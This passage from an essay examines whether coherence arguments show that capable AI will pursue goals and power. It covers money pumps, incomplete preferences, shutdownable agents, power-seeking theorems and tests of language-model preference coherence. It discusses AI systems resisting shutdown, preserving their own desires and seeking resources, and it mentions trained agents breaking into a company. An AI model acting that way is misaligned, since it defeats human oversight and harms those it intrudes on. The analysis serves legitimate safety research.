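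The larger difficulty is that Gustafsson argues that certain preferences are irrational, while the coherence argument is a forecast and requires that capable agents won't have those preferences. Gustafsson himself distinguishes the two claims. When Arkes and colleagues reported that people rarely let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly, he replied that this is no problem for his argument, because he is defending a standard of rationality and not a way to make money. That seems right, but it also means that we can't use his argument to predict what any particular agent will do.

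To turn the argument into a forecast, we have to assume that a capable agent will avoid sure losses, and will do so by having preferences that satisfy the axioms. It could avoid them in other ways. A program that stores its plan and carries it out will not pay Nora's fees, even if its preferences break the independence axiom. To rule this out, we would need a behavioural version of decision-tree separability, the claim that a capable agent's choices at each point will not depend on plans it has made or options it has passed up. Some philosophers think that resolute choice is irrational, but they haven't shown that nobody will build a resolute machine. Building one might even be sensible if it gets better results.

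Bales also doubts that a capable AI would need to make itself immune to every possible money pump. To exploit the AI, somebody would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the things it wants to trade. Satisfying the axioms would also give it little protection from people who deceive it, threaten it or know more than it does, and most exploitation works in these ways. The AI might do better to put its effort into learning how financial markets work than into making its preferences consistent. Acting exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, given a detailed description of the world, may also take more computation than any machine can manage.

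A self-improving AI might not want to remove a circle from its preferences, although Omohundro expected such systems to look for their own weaknesses and repair them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To give the successor consistent preferences, it must drop or reverse one of its own, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor will be paying for something worse.

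The pressure towards coherence could still matter despite these points. Bales notes that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, which would make its inconsistencies easier to find than a person's. He thinks it plausible that developers and competition will push AI systems closer to expected utility, especially in situations that the systems often meet or where exploitation is a real danger. An AI that trades electricity every hour would probably lose any circular preferences about electricity quite soon. It would be under much less pressure to change how it chooses between gambles that it will face only once.

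## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

Completeness, the first of the four axioms, requires an agent to be able to rank any two options. The academic with her three contracts and Nora with her lotteries could rank everything the dealer offered them. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so if a capable agent can do without it, the case for the rest of the theory is weaker too.

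Suppose Clara can train as an accountant or as a musician, and after months of thought she prefers neither. She might be indifferent, or she might have no ranking of the two. Raising the accountant's salary by $100 a year would show which. If she was indifferent, she will now choose accountancy, just as someone who doesn't care which of two $10 bills she gets will take the one that comes with an extra dollar. If she is as torn as before, she has a preferential gap between the two careers, though a big enough raise might still lead her to choose accountancy.

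Clara would always take the better paid of two otherwise identical accounting jobs, so she isn't overlooking the $100. This preference is why no utility function fits her. If having no preference between two jobs meant that they had equal utility, music would have the same utility as accountancy both with and without the raise. The raise would then be worth nothing to her, but she prefers to have it.

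Someone can choose between two options without being able to rank them, though economists have often assumed that the preferences revealed by her choices must be complete because she has to choose something in the end. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that we can sometimes tell from her choices whether she is indifferent between the options or unable to rank them. If Clara picks music on some days and accountancy on others, and keeps doing so after the raise, indifference is a poor explanation.

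### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can't rank two options and don't find them equally good either. In 1962 Robert Aumann worked out a version of their theory without completeness, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed it further in 2004. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, the agent in this theory has a set of utility functions instead of one:

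X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in the set.

If some of the functions favour X and others favour Y, the agent has no ranking of X and Y. If the set contains only one function, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Thornley gives an example in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. A person cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. Love might deserve a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, or the other way round.

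| Career | Love | Money | Total if money counts more | Total if love counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The accounting job with the raise scores higher than the one without it on both sets of weights, but whether either job scores higher than music depends on which set is used. Accountancy beats music on both sets if its money score is above 15, and loses on both if its money score is below about 6.7. Between those two scores, this person doesn't rank accountancy against music.

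Gaps in a ranking can also come from vague beliefs. You may be unable to choose between two insurance policies because you don't know how much risk you are willing to bear, or because you have only a rough idea of how likely you are to fall ill. In the second case, the theory represents your beliefs as a set of probabilities, and you prefer one policy only if it has higher expected utility under every one of them.

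### Do people have gaps?

Most experiments force people to choose, which hides any gaps in their preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti asked over 1,300 online participants to compare pairs of bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on some future date. For each pair, participants could prefer one bet, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid them according to what the estimate implied they would choose in a question they never saw. A guess might distort the estimate, so participants who didn't know had a reason to say so.

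In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair, but they said so in only about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous bets, 76% of participants said so at least once. Vague beliefs don't seem to be the main cause. Of those who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said they couldn't rank a pair, compared with 36% of those who were sure, and stating the odds made little difference.

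Forcing the same people to choose made them violate transitivity far more often. About a third of these violations were explained by pairs that they had declined to rank or had called equal, so some of the inconsistency in older experiments may come from making people choose when they have no preference. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference when they had to choose, which they interpret as a sign of hidden gaps in people's preferences. A single slip puts someone in that group, so the figure probably overstates how common gaps are. But random slips wouldn't explain why people reversed themselves most on the pairs that others most often said they couldn't rank.

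Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for incomplete preferences in choices with unknown odds. About half of their participants made choices that complete preferences can't explain without giving up a weak form of independence. A second experiment tested two explanations for this pattern. Of those who made such choices, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. So perhaps a quarter of all participants showed incomplete preferences that a taste for randomising wouldn't explain.

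People's rankings of whole lives also have gaps. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own income, health and social relations with alternatives, and 26% said at least once that they didn't know which was better. Such a person has a range of incomes at which a life in perfect health is neither better nor worse than her own, so a small raise won't settle which is better. People took longer over these answers, which suggests that they weren't just being careless.

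We can't tell from any of this evidence whether a person who says "I don't know" has no ranking or has one she hasn't worked out yet. Gaps in people's rankings also seem to matter less for everyday goods. In Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), 138 people picked as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, and most came close to maximising a single utility function with some ties.

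### A loss that nothing forces

The money pump for completeness needs only three options. Call the accounting job A, the same job for $100 a year less A−, and the music career B. Clara faces two choices, and knows about both from the start:

- First, she can take A or turn it down.
- If she turns it down, she can then take B or A−.

Her preferences allow her to turn down A, because she doesn't prefer it to B. They also allow her to take A−, because she doesn't prefer B to it. If she does both, she ends up with A− when she could have had A.

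Unlike the academic, whose preferences required her to pay, Clara could avoid a loss without going against any of her preferences, by taking A at the first choice or B at the second. A philosopher may think it bad enough that her preferences permit the loss. But anyone making a forecast about capable agents has to assume that they would sometimes take the permitted loss, and a simple habit would prevent that.

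Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once Clara has turned down A, she can't take A−, so she takes B and avoids the loss.

This policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose it did. She has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so she has to take Z, which she likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so if she had looked ahead, she would never have turned down X.

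Clara's resolve is easier to keep than Nora's, because Nora had to refuse a million dollars that she preferred at that moment, while Clara only has to make a choice that her preferences leave open. Clara does violate Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, since she would be free to take A− if she had never turned down A. It is easy to build a machine that records what it has turned down, though choosing on that basis may seem arbitrary to someone who thinks the past shouldn't matter.

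Clara could also miss out on a gain. Suppose she has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, the accounting job with an extra $100. If she accepted only swaps to something she preferred, she would keep A. Thornley therefore proposes a broader policy he calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, Clara rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to something she prefers, then picks arbitrarily from the rest. Here she rules out keeping A, makes the first swap, and ends up with either B or A+.

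### Contracts that remove gaps

An agent with several utility functions is a bit like a committee whose members can each veto a change. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that such a committee could avoid exploitation without having a utility function of its own. Four years later he had changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the problem with a pizza that they have to share:

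| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David receive offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

A contract could help. For example, John and David might expect that over 100 dinners they will hold mushroom and get a last offer of anchovy 20 times, and hold anchovy and get a last offer of pepperoni 40 times. John agrees to give up his veto, which allows all 20 of the first swaps. They also toss a coin, once, to decide whether David gives up his, which allows an average of 20 of the second swaps. On average, they eat as much anchovy as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which makes both of them better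 off. Whichever way the coin lands, a single utility function fits the committee's choices from then on.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like Clara's has a reason to remove them, either by committing itself in advance or by changing its preferences. They present this argument as a sketch and admit weaknesses, including that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

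Thornley replied that the committee loses out because of the veto rule, not the gaps in its preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule accepts the anchovy without any contract if it can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni. An agent that can't see this doesn't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth objected that real agents can usually plan ahead but don't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each swap as a gamble. Suppose Clara thinks that if she swaps A for B, there is an even chance she can later swap B for A+. Giving up A then amounts to an even chance of A+ or B, and she may have no ranking between that gamble and A.

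Another commenter thought that she must prefer the gamble, since it gives her something better than A half the time and never gives her anything worse. But this treats "unranked" as if it meant "at least as good", and Thornley showed that such reasoning leads in a circle. Write B+ and B− for slightly better and slightly worse versions of the music career. By the same reasoning:

- B beats a coin toss between B− and A+.
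- That coin toss beats A.
- A beats a coin toss between A− and B+.
- That coin toss beats B.

In each comparison, the preferred option gives a better outcome if the coin lands one way, and the two outcomes are unranked if it lands the other way. An agent that reasoned like this would have circular preferences, which are much easier to exploit than gaps in a ranking.

The argument for contracts is more convincing when someone else shapes the agent, because a designer or a training process might remove the gaps from a machine that can't look ahead for itself. Even then, the gain depends on which offers are common. Suppose a short-sighted Clara is equally likely to face a situation where picking B would lead to A+ and one where picking A would lead to B+. In each, she misses out if she picks the other option. She will miss out half the time whether she always picks A, always picks B or tosses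 a coin, so giving her a fixed preference wouldn't help.

### Do the gaps close by themselves?

Some critics think that an agent following Thornley's policy will gradually complete its preferences anyway. Each time Clara turns something down, she rules out everything worse than it. After enough choices, she may have so few options left that she behaves as if she had a complete ranking. Thornley accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

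Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent with gaps can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains by using a rule similar to Thornley's, even when it is uncertain what will happen. He also examined how far past choices restrict later ones, and he argues that the rule doesn't close any gaps if the agent knows from the start which choices it may face. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, even though it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

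Wentworth still objected that if the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, the gaps in its preferences have closed all at once. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, which a fixed strict preference wouldn't allow. They are partly talking about different things. An observer who sees only one series of choices may well find a utility function that fits it, but she couldn't have used that function to predict the choices beforehand.

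An agent that runs into options it had never imagined may have to close some gaps. But Petersen also proved that if all possible options fall into separate groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but none from different groups, then at least one option from each group always remains open. This assumption doesn't fit Clara if a big enough raise would make her choose accountancy, or the person with two sets of weights for love and money. The result therefore may not hold for the most familiar kind of gap.

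The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley wants to use gaps to build machines that people can switch off. An AI with a gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow might not use any resources to change the date. Wentworth worried that it would pick a plan in which its shutdown button gets pressed, or one in which it doesn't, and then stop anyone from interfering. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent this, though Petersen hadn't yet worked out how they would combine with his own rule. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps seems to have no reason to keep them, since turning a gap into a preference won't make it choose anything it now considers worse.

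Critics also make a more practical objection, that a rule for choosing doesn't tell anyone how to build a system that follows it. They say that nobody has described a capable and useful system with such gaps, and that an equally capable system without them would often be simpler. Petersen's theorems show that gaps needn't lead to losses, but they don't show that anyone will build an agent with gaps. The objection gives some reason to expect capable machines to have complete preferences, but it is a guess about engineering and has nothing to do with exploitation.

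### Who can avoid sure losses?

An agent whose strict preferences aren't circular can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility, provided it can foresee its choices and uses the options it has turned down to guide its later choices. Like the program that stores a plan and carries it out, such an agent is a counterexample to the claim that only coherent agents avoid dominated strategies. When it can't foresee its choices, it may miss some gains, but an expected-utility maximiser may too.

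Such an agent could still be dangerous. It fails to rank two options only when its utility functions disagree about them, and they may agree about many pairs. Both sets of weights for love and money, for example, favour a raise. If every utility function in an AI's set gave higher scores to having more resources, the AI would prefer more resources just as firmly as Omohundro's chess robot would. A gap in an AI's ranking makes it safer only if the gap covers the choice people worry about, such as whether to resist being switched off.

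## Does having a utility function mean pursuing goals in the world?

Some agents with stored plans or gaps in their rankings can avoid sure losses without being coherent. Even if capable agents will be coherent, the coherence argument still depends on its fourth step, from behaving like an expected-utility maximiser to steering the world towards certain outcomes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denied that this step follows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He grants that a very capable AI would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, but he objects that any other system would too if we can choose a utility function to fit its behaviour.

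### A robot that only twitches

Imagine a robot that constantly twitches and does nothing else. It doesn't try to twitch more often, or to stop anyone from unplugging it. A history is a full record of what the robot observes and does from start to finish. Suppose every history in which all its actions are twitches has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0. However the world turns out, the robot's history will be worth 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible.

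The same recipe works for any policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action given any history so far. We assign a utility of 1 to the histories in which every action is the one the policy picks, and 0 to the rest. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and one that follows a list of randomly generated actions.

The score has to be all or nothing. Shah described it as a point for each action that matches the policy, but a commenter noticed that this can fail if the robot might run out of power. Suppose its battery will last for 10 more actions, and using one to plug itself in would add another 10. With a point for each twitch, the robot would score 10 by only twitching and 19 by plugging itself in once. If any departure from the policy reduces the whole score to 0, the robot does best by only twitching.

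This is all consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Ranking lotteries over histories by their chance of producing a history worth 1 satisfies all four axioms, as does any ranking by expected utility. The theorem applies to any outcomes, whichever of them the agent prefers, so we can't infer from it whether the agent wants to win at chess, run a factory or twitch.

Shah also points out that in a world without chance, where an AI could predict exactly what would follow from each action, the axioms would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. People who worry about powerful AI would presumably worry just as much there, but it would be strange if transitivity alone made a machine dangerous.

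Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain a very accurate model of the world, and of how to change it, without ever acting on that model. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. He also expects that an AI would usually pursue goals if it calculated with an explicit utility function, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple.

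Omohundro also assumed goals rather than deriving them from rationality. In *The basic AI drives*, he defined an AI as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", and then argued that such a system would come to maximise expected utility. His robot likewise had the goal of playing chess from the start.

### When are two outcomes different?

Economists and philosophers had met a milder form of this problem long before. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes an apple when there are two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The contradiction goes away if we describe the single apple as "the last apple", which it would be rude to take.

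The philosopher John Broome discussed a similar case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

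To stop people from explaining away every inconsistency in this way, Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson applied the same kind of limit to Nora.

Shah's histories are the most detailed descriptions possible. Each one includes the actions that led to it, so two different actions never lead to the same history, and no later choice can contradict an earlier one. Broome's limit would rule out many of these distinctions for a rational person, but it is less useful for forecasts about machines. A machine can have preferences we may think pointless, such as preferences about how a robot arm moves. To predict what it will do, we need to know which outcomes it actually distinguishes.

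### Which assumptions make the claim testable?

Real purchases can fail a GARP test only because economists limit which outcomes count as different and assume that people prefer more food to less. Shah's critics have proposed several assumptions that might similarly make it possible for an AI's behavior to fail a test of utility maximization.

John Wentworth objected that we can often find out what a system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a robot can enter a red room on its left or a blue room on its right, and it enters the red one. We can swap the rooms to learn whether it wants to be in the red one. If it now enters the blue room, it was only turning left, and no utility function that ranks one room above the other fits both choices.

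Shah agreed that expected utility has content when we can make comparisons like this. But we learn something from swapping the rooms only if we assume that the robot doesn't care which way it turns. A utility function that gives 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right fits both choices. Shah was also criticizing a more abstract argument, in which all we know about the AI is that it is intelligent, so we have no behaviour to compare.

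In a 2019 reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot doesn't meet this criterion, because the shortest program that predicts it just prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and picked the one with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better. But most of us can best predict a good chess program's moves by asking which move would help it win.

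This rules out the twitching robot by requiring that the utility function help predict behavior. Shah worried that the best way to predict something depends on how much the observer knows. Some of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the machines had goals, and they may have no better way to predict them, but that is no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's test of program length depends less on the observer. But another commenter noted that to apply it to a new AI, we would first have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it will deceive us.

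In a review of Shah's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, agreed with his central claim but thought he had refuted something Yudkowsky never meant. On her reading, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent has goals and concludes that we should model it as maximising expected utility. That claim is easier to defend, but it can't support the fourth step of the coherence argument, because it assumes that the agent has goals, which is what that step is supposed to show. Kosoy also thought we could learn little from the conclusion without further limits on the utility function.

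Kosoy expects AI systems to have goals for a different reason. Defending people against a dangerous AI would take long and sophisticated plans in the physical world, and she regards the ability to make such plans as goal-directed almost by definition. Shah answered that a system can find plans without pursuing anything, as Google Maps does when it finds a route. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that resources are useful. Even if that is true, a planner can know that resources are useful without trying to get any for itself, and whether it tries depends on what people build it to do with its plans.

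### Caring only about the end

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, made one such assumption precise. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps. It always knows its current state, and its actions have perfectly predictable results. Only the final state has any value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, a trivial case in which every policy is optimal.

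Suppose the states are a kitchen, a hall and a cellar, and a robot can get from any room to any other in one step. If the robot only twitches, it will stay wherever it starts. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could go to the hall, so if it is behaving optimally, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall. It also stays in the hall when it starts there, so the hall must be at least as valuable as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the cellar, so all three rooms must have the same value.

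The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in a state s at time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ it can reach in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value among those available. Suppose the agent could go to either A or B from two different states, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. Then A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states the agent reaches from them. Each such inconsistency therefore forces two final states to have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must have equal value. The agent's choices between these groups never form a cycle, so we can rank the groups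 from worst to best and use the ranks as values.

An agent can pass this test and still be fairly inconsistent. Suppose it stays where it is when it's in the kitchen or the cellar, but always leaves the hall for the kitchen. Its behaviour fits a value of 1 each for the kitchen and the cellar, and 0 for the hall.

The theorem involves no trades or exploiters, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would run a money pump. But the result depends on the assumption that only the final state has value. Wentworth and Lorell note that if events along the way could also have value, any policy would be optimal for some set of values, which is Shah's point again. They conclude that coherence constrains behavior when an agent acts now for the sake of something distant. Their theorem can be used to test whether an agent is doing that, but it gives no reason to expect that it will. The theorem also involves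 no uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the agent weighs utilities by probabilities, and the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

### From goals to power

The next step in the coherence argument is that almost any goal about how the world turns out gives an AI a reason to survive and gain resources. Theorists have tried to prove this by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do.

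In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues showed that, for systems that maximise reward, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B and C. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. A comes first in two of them, so the AI stays on under the other four. Turner's theorems cover more complicated settings. If we take a utility function and reassign its numbers to the outcomes in every possible way, most of the resulting functions favour the choice that keeps more options open. He also showed that the same is true of most preference rankings that satisfy the VNM axioms, because each of them corresponds to a utility function.

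This works only if the outcomes are coarser than whole histories of actions and observations. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons ten times, and the outcomes are the possible sequences of presses. Of the 1,024 sequences, 512 start with each button. If utilities are assigned to these sequences at random, neither button is more likely to be the best first press, whatever the buttons do. Turner concluded that if an agent's preferences are over whole histories, knowing that they are coherent doesn't help us predict how it will behave.

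In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more doubtful about the link between goals and power. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random. He assumes that how well a world satisfies her desires has the same average for every possible world and is equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount, and that her desires about one world are independent of her desires about any other. He also lets her care about which choice she made, since a real agent might.

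If Sia has two one-off options, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a garden. With three or more options, she can be more likely to prefer some than others. If the strength of her desire for each world is also drawn from the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble averages several random numbers, so very high and very low ones tend to cancel out. A sure outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

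Gallow finds that when Sia faces a series of choices, she tends to pick options that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and pick from nine others, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait. In many simple cases she is also more likely than not to keep her present desires, since a later self with different desires may choose something she likes less.

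A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk its life. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Under the bell-curve assumption, she is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way. Gallow found no general bias towards resources, technology or a better mind. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because of what they would have to give up and how likely they are to fail.

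In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the idea. He assumes that any reassignment of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something. He measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and compares two positions it could choose.

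| What the stronger position offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker position offers, and others too | Chooses the stronger position more often than the weaker one |
| Every lottery the weaker position offers, with room to shift the odds slightly in any direction | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
| More than the weaker position offers, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | Chooses the stronger position at least as often as the weaker one |

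The second row holds because an agent in the stronger position can always improve on the best lottery that the weaker position offers, whatever it wants, by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even run a small risk to reach the stronger position. Tarsney thinks that survival is often close to being a stronger position in this sense. A destroyed agent has no influence on what happens, while a surviving agent could usually produce much the same result by doing nothing, and has other options as well.

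The first two rows apply only when the agent can reach the same outcomes from both positions, so they never apply in Gallow's main setting, where each outcome includes the choice that led to it. Tarsney also admits that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. We therefore often can't say which option gives more power, and in those cases the results don't help us predict the agent's choice. He expects them to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that capable agents must.

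### What training adds

All these results assume that an AI's goals are chosen at random. But developers train AI systems, and as Gallow acknowledges, you might expect an AI trained for a task to want to do that task.

In a 2026 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky answered Shah with an argument about training. In reinforcement learning, an automatic process grades what a system does and makes highly graded behaviour more likely. If the grades depend on later results, strategies that go round in circles will score badly. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of training would remove an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, though an AI could have one in theory. He thought this helped explain why OpenAI's agents could break into the AI company Hugging Face that July. The break-in is evidence that trained agents can pursue a result effectively, but it doesn't show that one utility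 function fits everything they do.

Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's case has two parts: the AI cares about outcomes, and a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. The commenter said Shah had shown only that the first part needs its own argument. One such argument is that developers already train systems on results, for example by automatically checking whether a program works. The commenter expects future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks that no theorem guarantees this, and that the lack of a guarantee matters for people trying to make AI safe.

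The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about making money and only want the prices to show funny numbers, so they leave easy profits everywhere. Someone objected that these teenagers would soon run out of pretend money, leaving players who traded consistently to set the prices. That is a fair point about markets, but it requires at least one player who wants to make money, because selection can favour agents that pursue an outcome only if some already exist.

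Training on results is a much better reason to expect goals than the VNM theorem is. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) had already argued that coherence arguments affect real agents through pressures like this. But developers grade a system only on what it does in the tasks they set. It can get good grades by pursuing the result or through habits that happen to produce it in those tasks. If the red room is always on the left during training, a robot with the goal of reaching it and a robot that always turns left will get the same grades.

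## Do more capable AI systems become more coherent?

If the same training can produce a robot that seeks the red room or one that always turns left, we can't tell from the theorems or the grades how capable machines will behave. Some writers on AI risk have therefore turned to a weaker argument. They argue that capable agents needn't be coherent, but that incoherence puts such agents at a disadvantage, so they will tend to become more coherent.

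### A pressure of unknown strength

Katja Grace made this case in her 2021 essay for AI Impacts. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks an agent can still be incoherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5.

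The mechanism behind the program's choices may favour both better memberships and saving money, but weigh them differently from one offer to the next. If so, even though an observer could say that the program just likes talking to gym salesmen, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways waste like this could lead to change. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may build or select agents that waste less, or less wasteful agents may outcompete the others. She also expects these changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to end up like Shah's twitching robot, which cares only about one exact series of movements. Once the agent stops undoing its own work, it will also have a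 stronger effect on the world in one direction.

Grace presents these as plausible guesses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions an agent must meet before the pressure changes it. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve its attention and must make it want to become coherent. Otherwise the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Many humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, which suggests that AI systems may also be slow to become coherent. But Grace notes that computers have quickly learned to do other things that took humans that long.

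Bales points out that successful institutions can be incoherent too. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member has them. Suppose three directors ranked desserts in the three ways the man in the café did on different visits. The board would prefer pie to brownies, brownies to cake, and cake to pie, each by two votes to one. If boards keep voting this way, either their circular preferences are rarely exploited or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the losses.

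Bales also raises the possibility that intelligence makes coherence harder. Some researchers have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that a more intelligent creature notices more differences between situations, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't think any of this is decisive.

Like Grace, he accepts Shah's point, so he argues that even a correct forecast of coherence would be nearly useless without some idea of the AI's utility function. He suggests, among other things, studying current systems, on the assumption that later ones will descend from them.

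### One word for three properties

Researchers who study current systems have used "coherence" for at least three properties: ranking options consistently, getting similar results on repeated attempts at the same task, and pursuing one aim throughout a long task. Only the first is part of coherence as the term is used in the coherence argument, and a system can rank options consistently without maximizing expected utility.

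A system can have one of these properties without the others. A program that always picks the first option on a list is repeatable, but its choices will contradict each other if someone reorders the list. A climber who tries a new route up the same mountain every summer has a single aim but gets different results each time. A woman with a consistent ranking of holidays may still get distracted halfway through booking one.

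### Rankings of options

When current language models choose between pairs of options, a single ranking of the options usually predicts most of their answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers estimated a utility for each outcome from some of a model's choices and used these utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

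*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured how often 20 models made circular choices among three options, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time. On one set of questions, more capable models tended to produce fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circles.

But some models strongly favour whichever option appears in a particular position, and these models are more likely to make circular choices. With those models excluded, the correlation on the same questions was −0.60 across 14 models. On a second set of questions, based on a collection of professional tasks called GDPval, it was only −0.25 across 13 models, and a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

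The researchers consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because choices that depend on an option's position in a list are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if we only want to know whether a model's choices fit a ranking. But if more capable models have mainly become less sensitive to position, the trend is weak evidence that they have firmer values.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for a large Llama model and OpenAI's frontier models, leaving little room for improvement. All the models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the choice between the first two. Someone who picks tea over coffee, but coffee once hot chocolate is also available, violates this requirement. Despite its name,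 the requirement is not the same as the independence axiom.

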